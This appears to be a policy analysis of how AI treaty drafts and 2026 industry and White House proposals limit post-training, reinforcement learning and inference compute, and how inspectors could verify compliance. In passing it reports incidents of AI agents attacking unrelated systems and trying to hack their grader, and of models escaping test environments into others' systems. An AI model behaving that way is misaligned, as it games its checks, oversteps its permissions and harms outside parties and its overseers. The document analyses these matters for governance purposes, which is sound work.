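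Inside those clusters, rerunning gives the most information, because the developer's records show what happened to the text. For an RL run, the records would have to include the problems, the rollouts, the scores and some intermediate versions of the model. Even if every R1-Zero rollout had reached its maximum length, the 0.21 trillion tokens of text would fit in less than a terabyte. The weights would need far more space. One copy of a model with 671 billion parameters takes about 1.3 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so all 10,400 versions would take about 14 petabytes. A developer would presumably save a fraction of them and let inspectors repeat some of the steps between the saved versions.

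RL also weakens one of the safeguards for rerunning. In pretraining, the developer can show that the training data came in a random order, which makes a false record much harder to construct. The developer can't do this in RL, because the model generates the data as training proceeds. Baker and colleagues think checks on how the model generated the data might make up for the loss, but they treat it as an open problem.

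Accurately declared RL could also cause false alarms because it uses chips inefficiently. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors treat declared work that seems unnecessarily slow as one sign of undeclared computing. Inspectors would need a realistic idea of how fast RL normally runs, and developers publish little about this.

The main consequence for treaty drafters is that a rule that covers only development saves less inspection than they might expect. If rollouts count as training, inspectors cannot ignore a chip just because it is doing inference. They need evidence of where its output goes, and this extra inspection grows with RL's share of the compute.

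Writing in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that inspectors can control the facilities they know about. Inspectors would combine cameras, sensors, on-chip mechanisms and rerunning. Where doubt remained, the operator would have to switch the chips off, a rule taken from MIRI's later draft treaty. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, so a company that could not show that its chips were serving customers rather than generating rollouts might have to stop both uses.

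## September to November 2025: a separate limit on post-training

No draft gave post-training its own numerical limit until September 2025, when MIRI proposed prohibiting post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its proposed limit for training in general.

MIRI has published two full draft treaty texts. The earlier, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which revises the articles and adds a long defence of them. Both texts would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades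 if necessary, while letting people keep using existing AI. MIRI describes the numbers in both texts as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

### What counts as training

The two drafts share their main definitions. Both define a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", and the examples include pretraining, fine-tuning, RL, large searches over training settings, and iterative self-play. The compute cap treaty of 2023 mentioned neither fine-tuning nor RL, so whether they counted as training was open to interpretation.

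The definition doesn't quite settle how to count RL, and neither draft mentions rollouts. But a program that learns by self-play has to generate the games it learns from, and it would be odd to count the compute for those games but not for a language model's attempts at a problem. Distillation is harder to fit in because, although the training itself counts, nothing in the definition includes the compute used to generate the training text or to build the model that wrote it. A new model trained just below the limit could therefore learn from the output of one trained with a hundred times as much compute.

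MIRI fixed the numerical-precision problem that weakened the 2023 treaty. Inspectors would count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers could not lower their count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. A 32-bit operation would presumably count as two.

Post-training means a training run "executed after a model's pre-training". Any training of a model that existed before the agreement also counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. Without the second rule, a company could resume pre-training an old model and claim the larger allowance.

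The boundary is easier to get around for new models. In both drafts, pretraining lasts until a developer starts adapting the model to particular tasks or domains, and it can include RL done before that point. A developer could do general-purpose RL earlier and argue that it fell under the 10^24 limit instead of the 10^23 one. Inspectors would see the training code for any run of that size and could object, but the definition gives them little basis for doing so.

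### The three limits and the reasons for them

The table shows the three thresholds and how long 16 H100s would need to reach each. Sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, is the most anyone could keep together outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' rated speed, which gives the same rate as 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. They give the times for 10^22 and 10^24; the time for 10^23 follows from the same rate.

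| Threshold | Rule above it | 16 H100s, MIRI's assumptions | 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report the run and obtain approval | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training of any kind | 2 years | 5 years |

MIRI set the cluster size and the training limits to work together. An illegal training run on unmonitored chips would take two years, which makes it impractical, and the authorities might notice it. But reaching the post-training limit would take only 73 days at the chips' full rated speed. Someone with 16 H100s and an openly released model could exceed that limit by ordinary fine-tuning in a few months without ever having to declare the chips. RL would take between one and four years on the same chips, at the 5–20% of rated speed that Denain and Wu assume for it.

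The 10^24 FLOP limit is deliberately cautious. MIRI notes that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. It expected an agreement to take one or two years to enter into force. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, so by then 10^24 FLOP would do what took between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 in 2025, a range that includes both models. MIRI did not consider such models dangerous, so the limit leaves a margin, though MIRI adds that recent progress looks faster than threefold a year.

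Nobody can calculate how large the margin should be. The measured relation between compute and prediction error is a poor guide to abilities such as doing AI research, and it holds only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI describes the limits as gambles that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 FLOP, the most anyone may use unsupervised, is too little even with methods developed illegally afterwards. It argues for a low number by comparing the situation to driving in fog, where a driver who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake.

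That reasoning concerns training as a whole, and MIRI gives no separate calculation for the 10^23 limit. The limit is not especially strict. By the usual rule of thumb, it would allow fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on about 520 billion tokens, and it would also allow RL on roughly the scale of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. It is stricter for larger models, since each token takes more compute. A 405-billion-parameter model would reach the limit after about 41 billion tokens.

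### Models that already exist

The notes to the November agreement give a practical reason for the separate limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. MIRI also cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP. Governments cannot recall models that thousands of people have copied. Scher and colleagues conclude that it is not feasible to prevent people from using these models, but it is feasible to prevent large modifications to them, because such modifications require many chips for a long time.

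The 2023 treaty banned running or possessing any model above its limit. MIRI's version is more realistic but concedes more. Any model that exists when the agreement starts stays legal, however much compute was used to train it, and its owner may use up to 10^23 FLOP for further post-training. For a model like Grok 4, whose post-training Ord put at about 10^26 FLOP, that is a thousandth of the post-training compute already used.

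The notes state that the 10^23 limit "is meant to apply" to models created before the agreement, but the articles are broader. Article IV bans "any post-training run" above the threshold, and the definition of post-training covers new models as well as old ones. In November, Scher and colleagues gave the threshold its own definition and added in brackets "e.g., of models trained before the agreement", which makes old models an example and doesn't restrict the limit to them. If the drafters had wanted to cover only old models, the sentence classing all training of old models as post-training would have been enough.

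Suppose a company pretrains a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP after the agreement has started, then uses another 2 × 10^23 on RL. The total of 7 × 10^23 is well below the general limit. The notes would allow this, but Article IV would not, because the RL run is twice the limit for post-training. An inspector would have to follow the article, since MIRI offers the notes only as commentary.

MIRI does not argue for the broader rule, though a draft might reasonably set a lower limit on RL for new models too, since RL can add a great deal of capability for little compute. MIRI's later explanation of the thresholds first states the post-training limit without restricting it to older models, then adds that people may post-train older models up to that limit. The notes are probably the better guide to what the drafters wanted, because they state the limit's purpose. The ambiguity would matter most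 to developers of new reasoning models, who would be the most likely to use more than 10^23 FLOP on RL while staying under 10^24 overall.

### Several runs on one model

Neither draft has a clause that adds up compute across successive training runs. Article IV compares each run with the thresholds. If the thresholds apply only to individual runs, a developer could give an old model 9 × 10^22 FLOP of RL, save the result, and train it with another 9 × 10^22, as often as it liked. Each run of that size would need approval, and inspectors who recognised the model could refuse. Inspectors would not be told about runs below 10^22 FLOP. At MIRI's assumed speed, 16 unmonitored H100s could complete 50 runs of just under 10^22 FLOP in a year, for a total of about 5 × 10^23, five times the post-training limit.

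The definition of a training run gives some protection. It treats a large search over training settings as a single process, so a hundred parallel trials would count together. It also includes iterative self-play, and an inspector could argue that repeated rounds in which a model generates data and then learns from it belong to one run. A series of separate fine-tuning jobs is harder to fit into either category. A government could fall back on Article I, which forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but it would have to show that the small runs had that effect.

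Scher and colleagues seem to have meant the 10^24 FLOP limit to cover all of a model's training compute. Their commentary describes the limits as applying to "the total operations used to train an AI". This would explain the separate post-training limit. If all the compute that ever went into a model counted towards 10^24, nobody could lawfully fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, because its pretraining had already exceeded the limit. The 10^23 FLOP limit would therefore be a separate allowance for old models. For new models, developers could use 10^24 FLOP in total, divided between pretraining and RL however they liked.

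That scheme is coherent and fits the notes. To put it into law, Article IV would have to limit the total training a new model has received, and the total an old model has received since the agreement started. Inspectors would then need a training history for each model, such as the transcripts in Shavit's scheme.

### Approval and the list of permitted techniques

A developer must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before starting it, submit the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give officials supervised access to the data. Officials may ask for intermediate versions of the model and order a pause if they see worrying abilities. Much ordinary fine-tuning would be exempt from these rules, since 10^22 FLOP is enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens. For an RL run, officials would learn more from intermediate versions than from the initial report,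 because the rollouts don't exist before training starts.

Article IV of the September treaty treats 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. The November agreement requires written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the training site. If France joined, a French company would need the consent of both governments to do a few weeks of RL. The two vetoes suit an agreement that Scher and colleagues designed for countries that don't trust one another, but they would also let either power obstruct a competitor.

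The November text adds an AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved methods kept by the agreement's technical body. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the list. MIRI expects the list to contain algorithms that existed before the agreement. If inspectors found an unfamiliar algorithm in a developer's code, they would have evidence that somebody had broken the separate ban on research.

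For post-training, the whitelist could matter more than the FLOP limit. A more efficient RL algorithm would let a developer gain more from the same 10^23 FLOP, and counting operations would not reveal this. The whitelist prevents this for as long as inspectors can recognise new methods. The technical body could also leave distillation off the list, which would address one of the omissions in the definitions. None of this applies below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody examines the code.

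### Inference on monitored chips

Neither draft limits how much anyone may run a permitted model, but both control the chips it runs on. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each country must move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Owners keep their chips and may use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

At these facilities, the officials verify that chips are not doing anything prohibited, "such as large-scale AI training". Article VII lets them limit the bandwidth between chips and the chips' calculation speed, memory speed and arithmetic precision. The stated purpose of the bandwidth and speed limits is to distinguish "permitted inference" from prohibited training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested such a bandwidth limit on a small cluster and found that it let inference continue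 but made ordinary distributed training impractically slow.

Aguirre proposed his speed cap to keep AI from working too fast for people to follow, whereas MIRI would slow chips down only to make training detectable. Under MIRI's proposal, a data centre could run inference at any speed if officials could verify its work in some other way.

If they cannot verify it, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This is the strictest rule on inference in either draft, and it depends on verification technology rather than on any danger from the model. Scher and colleagues think the security features of current chips are too weak for remote monitoring, and estimate that better ones would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site continuously, or the chips would have to be off.

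Under the agreement, clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents need no inspection, but a cluster that size can run DeepSeek-R1. The model takes up about 670 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits per parameter, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At a tenth of their rated speed, the chips could generate nearly two billion tokens a day with it. Someone could therefore run long reasoning on a few dangerous questions unobserved, provided an existing open model is good enough.

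Access to inference is also the main benefit of joining. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips from members, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop them from renting chips or using models online. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

### Why MIRI leaves inference alone, and when it would not

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They also consider inference much harder to police than training, because inspectors would have to know what a permitted model is being used for, rather than establish that nobody is creating a new one. AI companies already watch for customers who want help with biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they miss. Scher and colleagues expect such monitoring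 to become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improve.

They name two developments that would change their minds. If someone trains a model that "could cause catastrophic harm via inference", they think governments would have to control inference as well as training. The same applies if a model can "substantially automate AI development itself", because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. They warn that such controls would be more invasive than anything in the draft, and cite this as a reason to stop early.

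This condition appears in the argument for the agreement but not in its articles. No clause defines when a model becomes that capable, assigns anyone to decide whether it has, or provides for controls on inference afterwards. The technical body can adjust definitions and thresholds, but a new restriction on use would probably need an amendment, and the United States and China would both have to agree to it. They would be negotiating when these models had become most valuable to them.

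MIRI imagined the agreement entering into force one or two years later, and in the same document called it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research autonomously "in just a couple of years". By those estimates, the second condition could be met at about the time the agreement began, and the 2026 drafts had to address that possibility directly.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their plan, which assumes that progress requires large amounts of training compute. They name OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models as an early sign that this may be changing. They believe the agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon. They worry most about a sudden innovation that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed for a given result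 about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. A comparable advance in reasoning could apply to every model already in circulation, and lowering the training threshold would not affect those models.

Article XIII provides for tests to help officials decide when to change the thresholds. In the notes, Scher and colleagues give the example of a new prompting method that makes an old AI perform much better. But the article covers models that developers create through declared training after the agreement starts, so it doesn't cover an old model that nobody has retrained, which is the kind in the example.

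### Research into better inference

MIRI's main protection against such advances is a ban on research. The two drafts word it differently, and the difference affects inference.

The September treaty restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if they would improve capabilities or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". Article II excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The treaty would restrict a new model design that halved the cost of each answer, because design is one of the listed methods and the change would make use more efficient. It would not restrict a new way of making an existing model check its own answers without changing its parameters, even if this greatly improved the model's capabilities.

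In November Scher and colleagues removed deployment and use from the wording, narrowing it to methods for training general-purpose systems that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop them. However, the notes to the same article state that the ban would need to cover advances in the algorithms used in "pre-training, post-training, and inference".

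The two can be reconciled, with some effort, because Article VIII begins with a general statement that the agreement restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence, and introduces its list of topics with "includes". The division in charge of research controls could therefore decide that the article covers a powerful new inference method that the list does not mention, but a researcher reading the article could not know this in advance. In an online discussion of the draft, a member of MIRI's team conceded that they did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

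The research ban may also restrict inference indirectly. Each country must prevent banned research "by any entity" on its territory, and nothing suggests an exception for research done by a model. MIRI's May 2026 summary is more explicit than the treaty text. It describes Article VII as requiring facilities to confirm that their chips do not perform "prohibited training or research", while the article itself gives only large-scale training as an example. To confirm that chips are not used for banned research, inspectors would have to look at what a model is working on, which is the kind of monitoring MIRI hoped to avoid.

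### From September to May

The thresholds did not change between the versions. Most of the revision concerned who would enforce them.

| | September 2025 treaty | November 2025 agreement | May 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing body | New international agency with a 15-member council | Council of the United States and China, which can admit others | As in November |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned for any model | Banned for any model; notes say older models | Banned, with no mention of older models |
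| Approval above 10^22 FLOP | Silence for 30 days counts as consent | Written consent of US and Chinese inspectors | Approval of US and Chinese inspectors |
| Permitted techniques | No list | Whitelist | Not mentioned |
| Research ban | Includes efficiency of deployment and use | Training methods; notes add inference | As in the November article |
| Chip checks look for | Prohibited activities, such as large-scale training | The same | Prohibited training or research |

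The summary omits much for brevity, so the fact that it doesn't mention older models is weak evidence that MIRI meant the post-training limit to be general. But a reader who relies on the summary will think the broader rule applies.

The change in governance also affects how quickly the limits could change as post-training or inference improves. In both drafts the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Approval took a majority of the 15 members in the September draft, but the November draft required both the United States and China to agree, so either could restore the old limit by doing nothing. Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it makes the rules equally hard to tighten.

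### Objections to the thresholds

Some readers thought the limits too low to be politically possible. One pointed out that the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times MIRI's limit and California's is a hundred times MIRI's, so governments would be asked to ban models that existing laws don't single out. MIRI's team replied that it had focused on what would be safe. The comparison is also a weaker objection than it looks, because the European and Californian rules impose paperwork and precautions on the largest developers. A regulator who wants to identify the leading models will naturally choose a higher number than one who wants to stop progress well short of danger.

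Another reader objected that the limit of 16 H100s was too low. The largest training runs took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 chips running at half their 16-bit speed would need almost 2,000 years to perform that many. The reader calculated that even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, clusters of 64 chips would need about 50 years to match those runs. MIRI's team answered that its limit was 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26, and that 8-bit arithmetic would double the speed. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months and the post-training limit in 18 days, so 64 is too many if 10^24 is the right limit. MIRI's limit of 16 chips was already double the eight that the book gives as clearly safe.

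The opposite complaint, that nobody could enforce limits this low, is more serious. MIRI admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI survey that had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it used public sources and looked only for large sites. A forum post about their work, *Is a pause enforceable*, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that deliberate concealment could raise that threshold.

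MIRI's limits are far below that. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. A hundred H100s, few enough to fit in a shipping container, would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in the same time by fine-tuning an old model. The post-training limit is therefore harder to enforce, though a violator would also gain less from breaking it.

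For clusters of this size, Scher and colleagues would have governments require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records, interview people who build data centres, protect whistleblowers, and allow up to 20 challenge inspections in each country every year. They don't rely on satellites. Their methods should find most chips that honest companies own, but are weaker against a government that wants to hide some. Scher and colleagues accept that a country could undermine its own search. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightens the rule on cluster size by adding a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, to make it more expensive to train a model secretly across many small sites.

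Another objection is that dangerous AI might need much less compute than people assume. One reader thought 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in little more than a day, might be enough for superintelligence, and argued for a plan that would not depend on enforcing a limit that low. MIRI has no threshold that would help in this case. Scher and colleagues would rely on the research ban to keep anyone from discovering how to build superintelligence with so little compute. They reject monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They also considered destroying the world's AI chips, which would give other countries far more time to react if one broke the agreement. They decided against it because they think governments can track the chips and people would lose the use of existing AI.

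Other critics want the limits higher so that researchers can study safety on more capable models. They argue that experiments on such models, and help from them, could make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems able to do this research might not be trustworthy or controllable, and that building better ones adds to the risk. Article IV does allow some safety evaluations and other work that the technical body considers safe. The body can authorise such runs above 10^24 FLOP, and can presume approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. But the clause does not mention the post-training limit, so a team that wanted to put 2 × 10^23 FLOP of safety training into an existing model would need officials to read the clause as covering that limit too.

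## 2026: proposals made when AI already helps to build AI

MIRI's November 2025 agreement does not restrict inference, though its drafters wrote that governments would have to control it once a model could substantially automate AI development. By September 2026, the head of a leading AI company was arguing that AI's help in building new models had already made progress much faster. Over the next three months, company leaders and the White House made proposals that mostly concern how capable a model is, who inspects the company, and what the company may do with its newest model before releasing it. The proposals contain little about amounts of compute.

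### Koopmanschap and Barten's survey

The drafts with numerical limits on compute are older. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals that first appeared between August 2024 and November 2025. They chose texts that describe enforcement or verification in substantial detail and left out those that mainly discuss institutions or propose a single policy. The survey therefore omits the 2023 treaties and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten co-wrote.

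The paper groups policies into those that stop monitored data centres from breaking the rules, those that keep new chips out of unmonitored hands, and those that find chips already hidden. For each group, it examines how small a dangerous cluster could become before the policies stopped working. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones still work fairly well as clusters shrink, because inspectors can watch chips individually and very few companies make them. Finding hidden chips is the first to stop working. In the main study the paper relies on, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The paper acknowledges that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

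An appendix lists the thresholds in the four proposals that have them.

| Proposal | Training: ban / regulation starts | Post-training | Speed: ban / regulation starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP / none | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 / 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | None / 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 / 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability | 10^19 / 10^17 FLOP/s |
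| Aguirre | 10^27 / 10^25 FLOP | None | 10^20 / 10^18 FLOP/s |

One proposal has a numerical limit on post-training. Aguirre has no separate limit on post-training because his method already adds it to the training total. Two proposals ban computing above a given speed, but Aguirre's ban applies to a model's outputs, while the one in *A Narrow Path* seems to apply to clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues gave 10^25 FLOP only as an example. The appendix has no category for inference, so it doesn't show which drafts restrict running a model.

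Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside consumer chips, legal and commercial obstacles, responses to detected violations, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their analysis applies to any compute threshold, however low, but detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That may be tolerable if the aim is to stop large training runs, but running a model takes far fewer chips. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so 100 H100s in one shipping container, running at a tenth of their rated speed, could generate 135,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 2,700 copies of the model, each working at 50 tokens a second. The copies would need more chips to run experiments, but a ban on automated AI research would still be much harder to enforce against hidden clusters than a ban on large training runs.

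### The September plan and the White House Accord

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down AI development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

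In both cases the danger comes from running models, yet the plan does not limit inference. It has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting training. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, so they could look at RL. They would have access like an employee's, so they could presumably also see how a company uses its models internally. The plan thus covers post-training and internal use through inspection, without setting a threshold for either.

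Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably. Karpf objects that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the leadership of the company currently winning the race.

The US government chose to let AI companies police themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent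 board members oversee the whole arrangement. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

The controls apply "during training and deployment", which would ordinarily include post-training. They may not cover internal use, because companies often use "deployment" to mean release to customers. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered several incidents that occurred during testing. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in testing.

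### A law with five principles

At the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He repeated that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), which describes the principles, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

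- A company would assess the risks each time it started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release.
- Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the company, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept pace.

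The duty to assess a model before internal use would close the gap in rules, such as the EU's, that begin when a company puts a model on the market. None of the principles mentions post-training, so it is unclear whether a company that begins a large new round of RL on last year's base model has "started training" a frontier model. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built several generations of flagship models on one base, so a law triggered only by pretraining would have missed most of them.

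Anthropic has voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. The delay does not prevent further RL on its existing models, and RL can now use as much compute as pretraining. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its RL, pretraining and inference teams to safety and security. This may well slow its RL, but outsiders could not verify compliance with a treaty from staff transfers.

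### The waiting period

The waiting period is the 2026 proposal that comes closest to a control on inference. It restricts what a company may use its newest model for, but not how much inference the company runs. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but may use it for safety and security work.

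A treaty that adopted this proposal would have to define when training ends, because developers do RL in several rounds and can use an intermediate version before the last one. During RL the new model also generates the text it learns from, which is a kind of self-improvement, but this happens before the period set by the proposal begins. The safety exemption would also be hard to apply. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and usually more useful as well, so somebody would have to judge the purpose of a great many experiments. Evaluators embedded in a company could do this there, but sensors outside the building could not provide the information needed.

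The wait may not delay superintelligence by much either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting group's model of how AI research might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two".

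The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes six more generations of Claude before the critical point. Even if all research stopped during each wait, that would add up to a delay of 84 days.

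Gould and Bostock say the delay is small because a company can still run older models on as many chips as it likes. The forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions, but this reason is convincing whatever the exact numbers. A limit on the total inference used for research would restrict older models too, and would slow research more than a wait would. Anthropic describes its wait as an experiment and may lengthen it.

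### OpenAI's limits on capability

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The online-learning writer Stephen Downes quotes its two principles in a commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026). The principles are that these limits should evolve and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

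Capability limits are attractive now that reasoning models exist because they cover gains from pretraining, RL and longer reasoning, provided that the tests allow for all three. However, MIRI's objection to such limits still applies, because a company learns that it has crossed one only after the model exists.

Much depends on the test, and according to Downes, OpenAI refers to a measure called perplexity. In its usual sense, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It equals e raised to the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

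A limit on how well a model predicts text would be a sensible way to track pretraining, but it would track post-training and inference compute poorly. RL rewards correct answers, so it can make a model much better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Letting a model attempt a problem 1,000 times does not change its perplexity. Unless OpenAI measures prediction after the model has had time to reason, this kind of limit would miss much the same gains as a limit on pretraining compute.

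Downes calls the whole proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is a little harsh, because Aguirre's and MIRI's limits are adjustable too. A duty to show safeguards before going further would also constrain the company if someone else judged those safeguards, but the two principles do not specify who would.

| 2026 proposal | What it limits | Post-training | Use inside the company | Use by customers |
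|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September plan | The pace of progress, by later agreement | Evaluators examine training | Evaluators have access | Not named in the three steps |
| White House Accord | Nothing by number | Part of training | Unclear | Monitored, with no cap |
| Amodei's proposed law | Capability; early use of new models | Not named | Risk assessment, then a wait | Testers could block release |
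| OpenAI's two principles | Capability relative to people | Only through its effect on capability | Not named | Not named |

### Proposals for a deal with China

None of the four is a treaty. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and in his second essay he welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Others have suggested possible bases for a fuller agreement. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. In November, Chinese and Western researchers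 published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how far the two countries could cooperate in checking shared commitments.

Verification would be the hardest part of the 2026 proposals to carry over into a treaty. An evaluator from an American nonprofit can work inside an American company, but neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to give the other's evaluators the access an employee has to its best models. MIRI's drafts would require less access, since American and Chinese inspectors would check chips and training code. The 2025 RAND study would leave most of the checking to computers that report only whether a company complied. Tests of a declared model could work in similar ways. A waiting period could too, if the new model were not allowed to run at all, because inspectors could compare the fingerprint of the model in use with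 that of the new one. But if safety work were exempt, inspectors would have to find out what the new model was working on.

### Does running AI speed up AI research?

The argument for controlling inference separately is that a company can use its existing models to find better ways of building the next ones. A limit on training would not stop this research, and would become less effective as the research succeeded.

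The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and began an independent assessment of Anthropic in the autumn. The Straits Times reports that in November METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This agrees with Amodei's account of the months since summer, but it is an estimate for one company, and nobody can observe how fast that company would improve its models without AI. Amodei also says that models cannot yet build their successors without people, though they may be able to soon.

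It is also unclear how much of any speed-up depends on inference. AI research consists partly of thinking and programming, which a model can do, and partly of experiments, many of which are small training runs. Suppose each takes half the time. If AI makes the first half ten times faster but does not speed up the experiments, a project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its former time, so it is 1.8 times as fast. No amount of further inference could make it more than twice as fast. In that case a government could slow research by restricting experiments, without restricting inference. MIRI's reporting duty above 10^22 FLOP would cover the larger experiments. The limit on the speed-up could rise, however, because a better model may also choose better experiments and need fewer of them.

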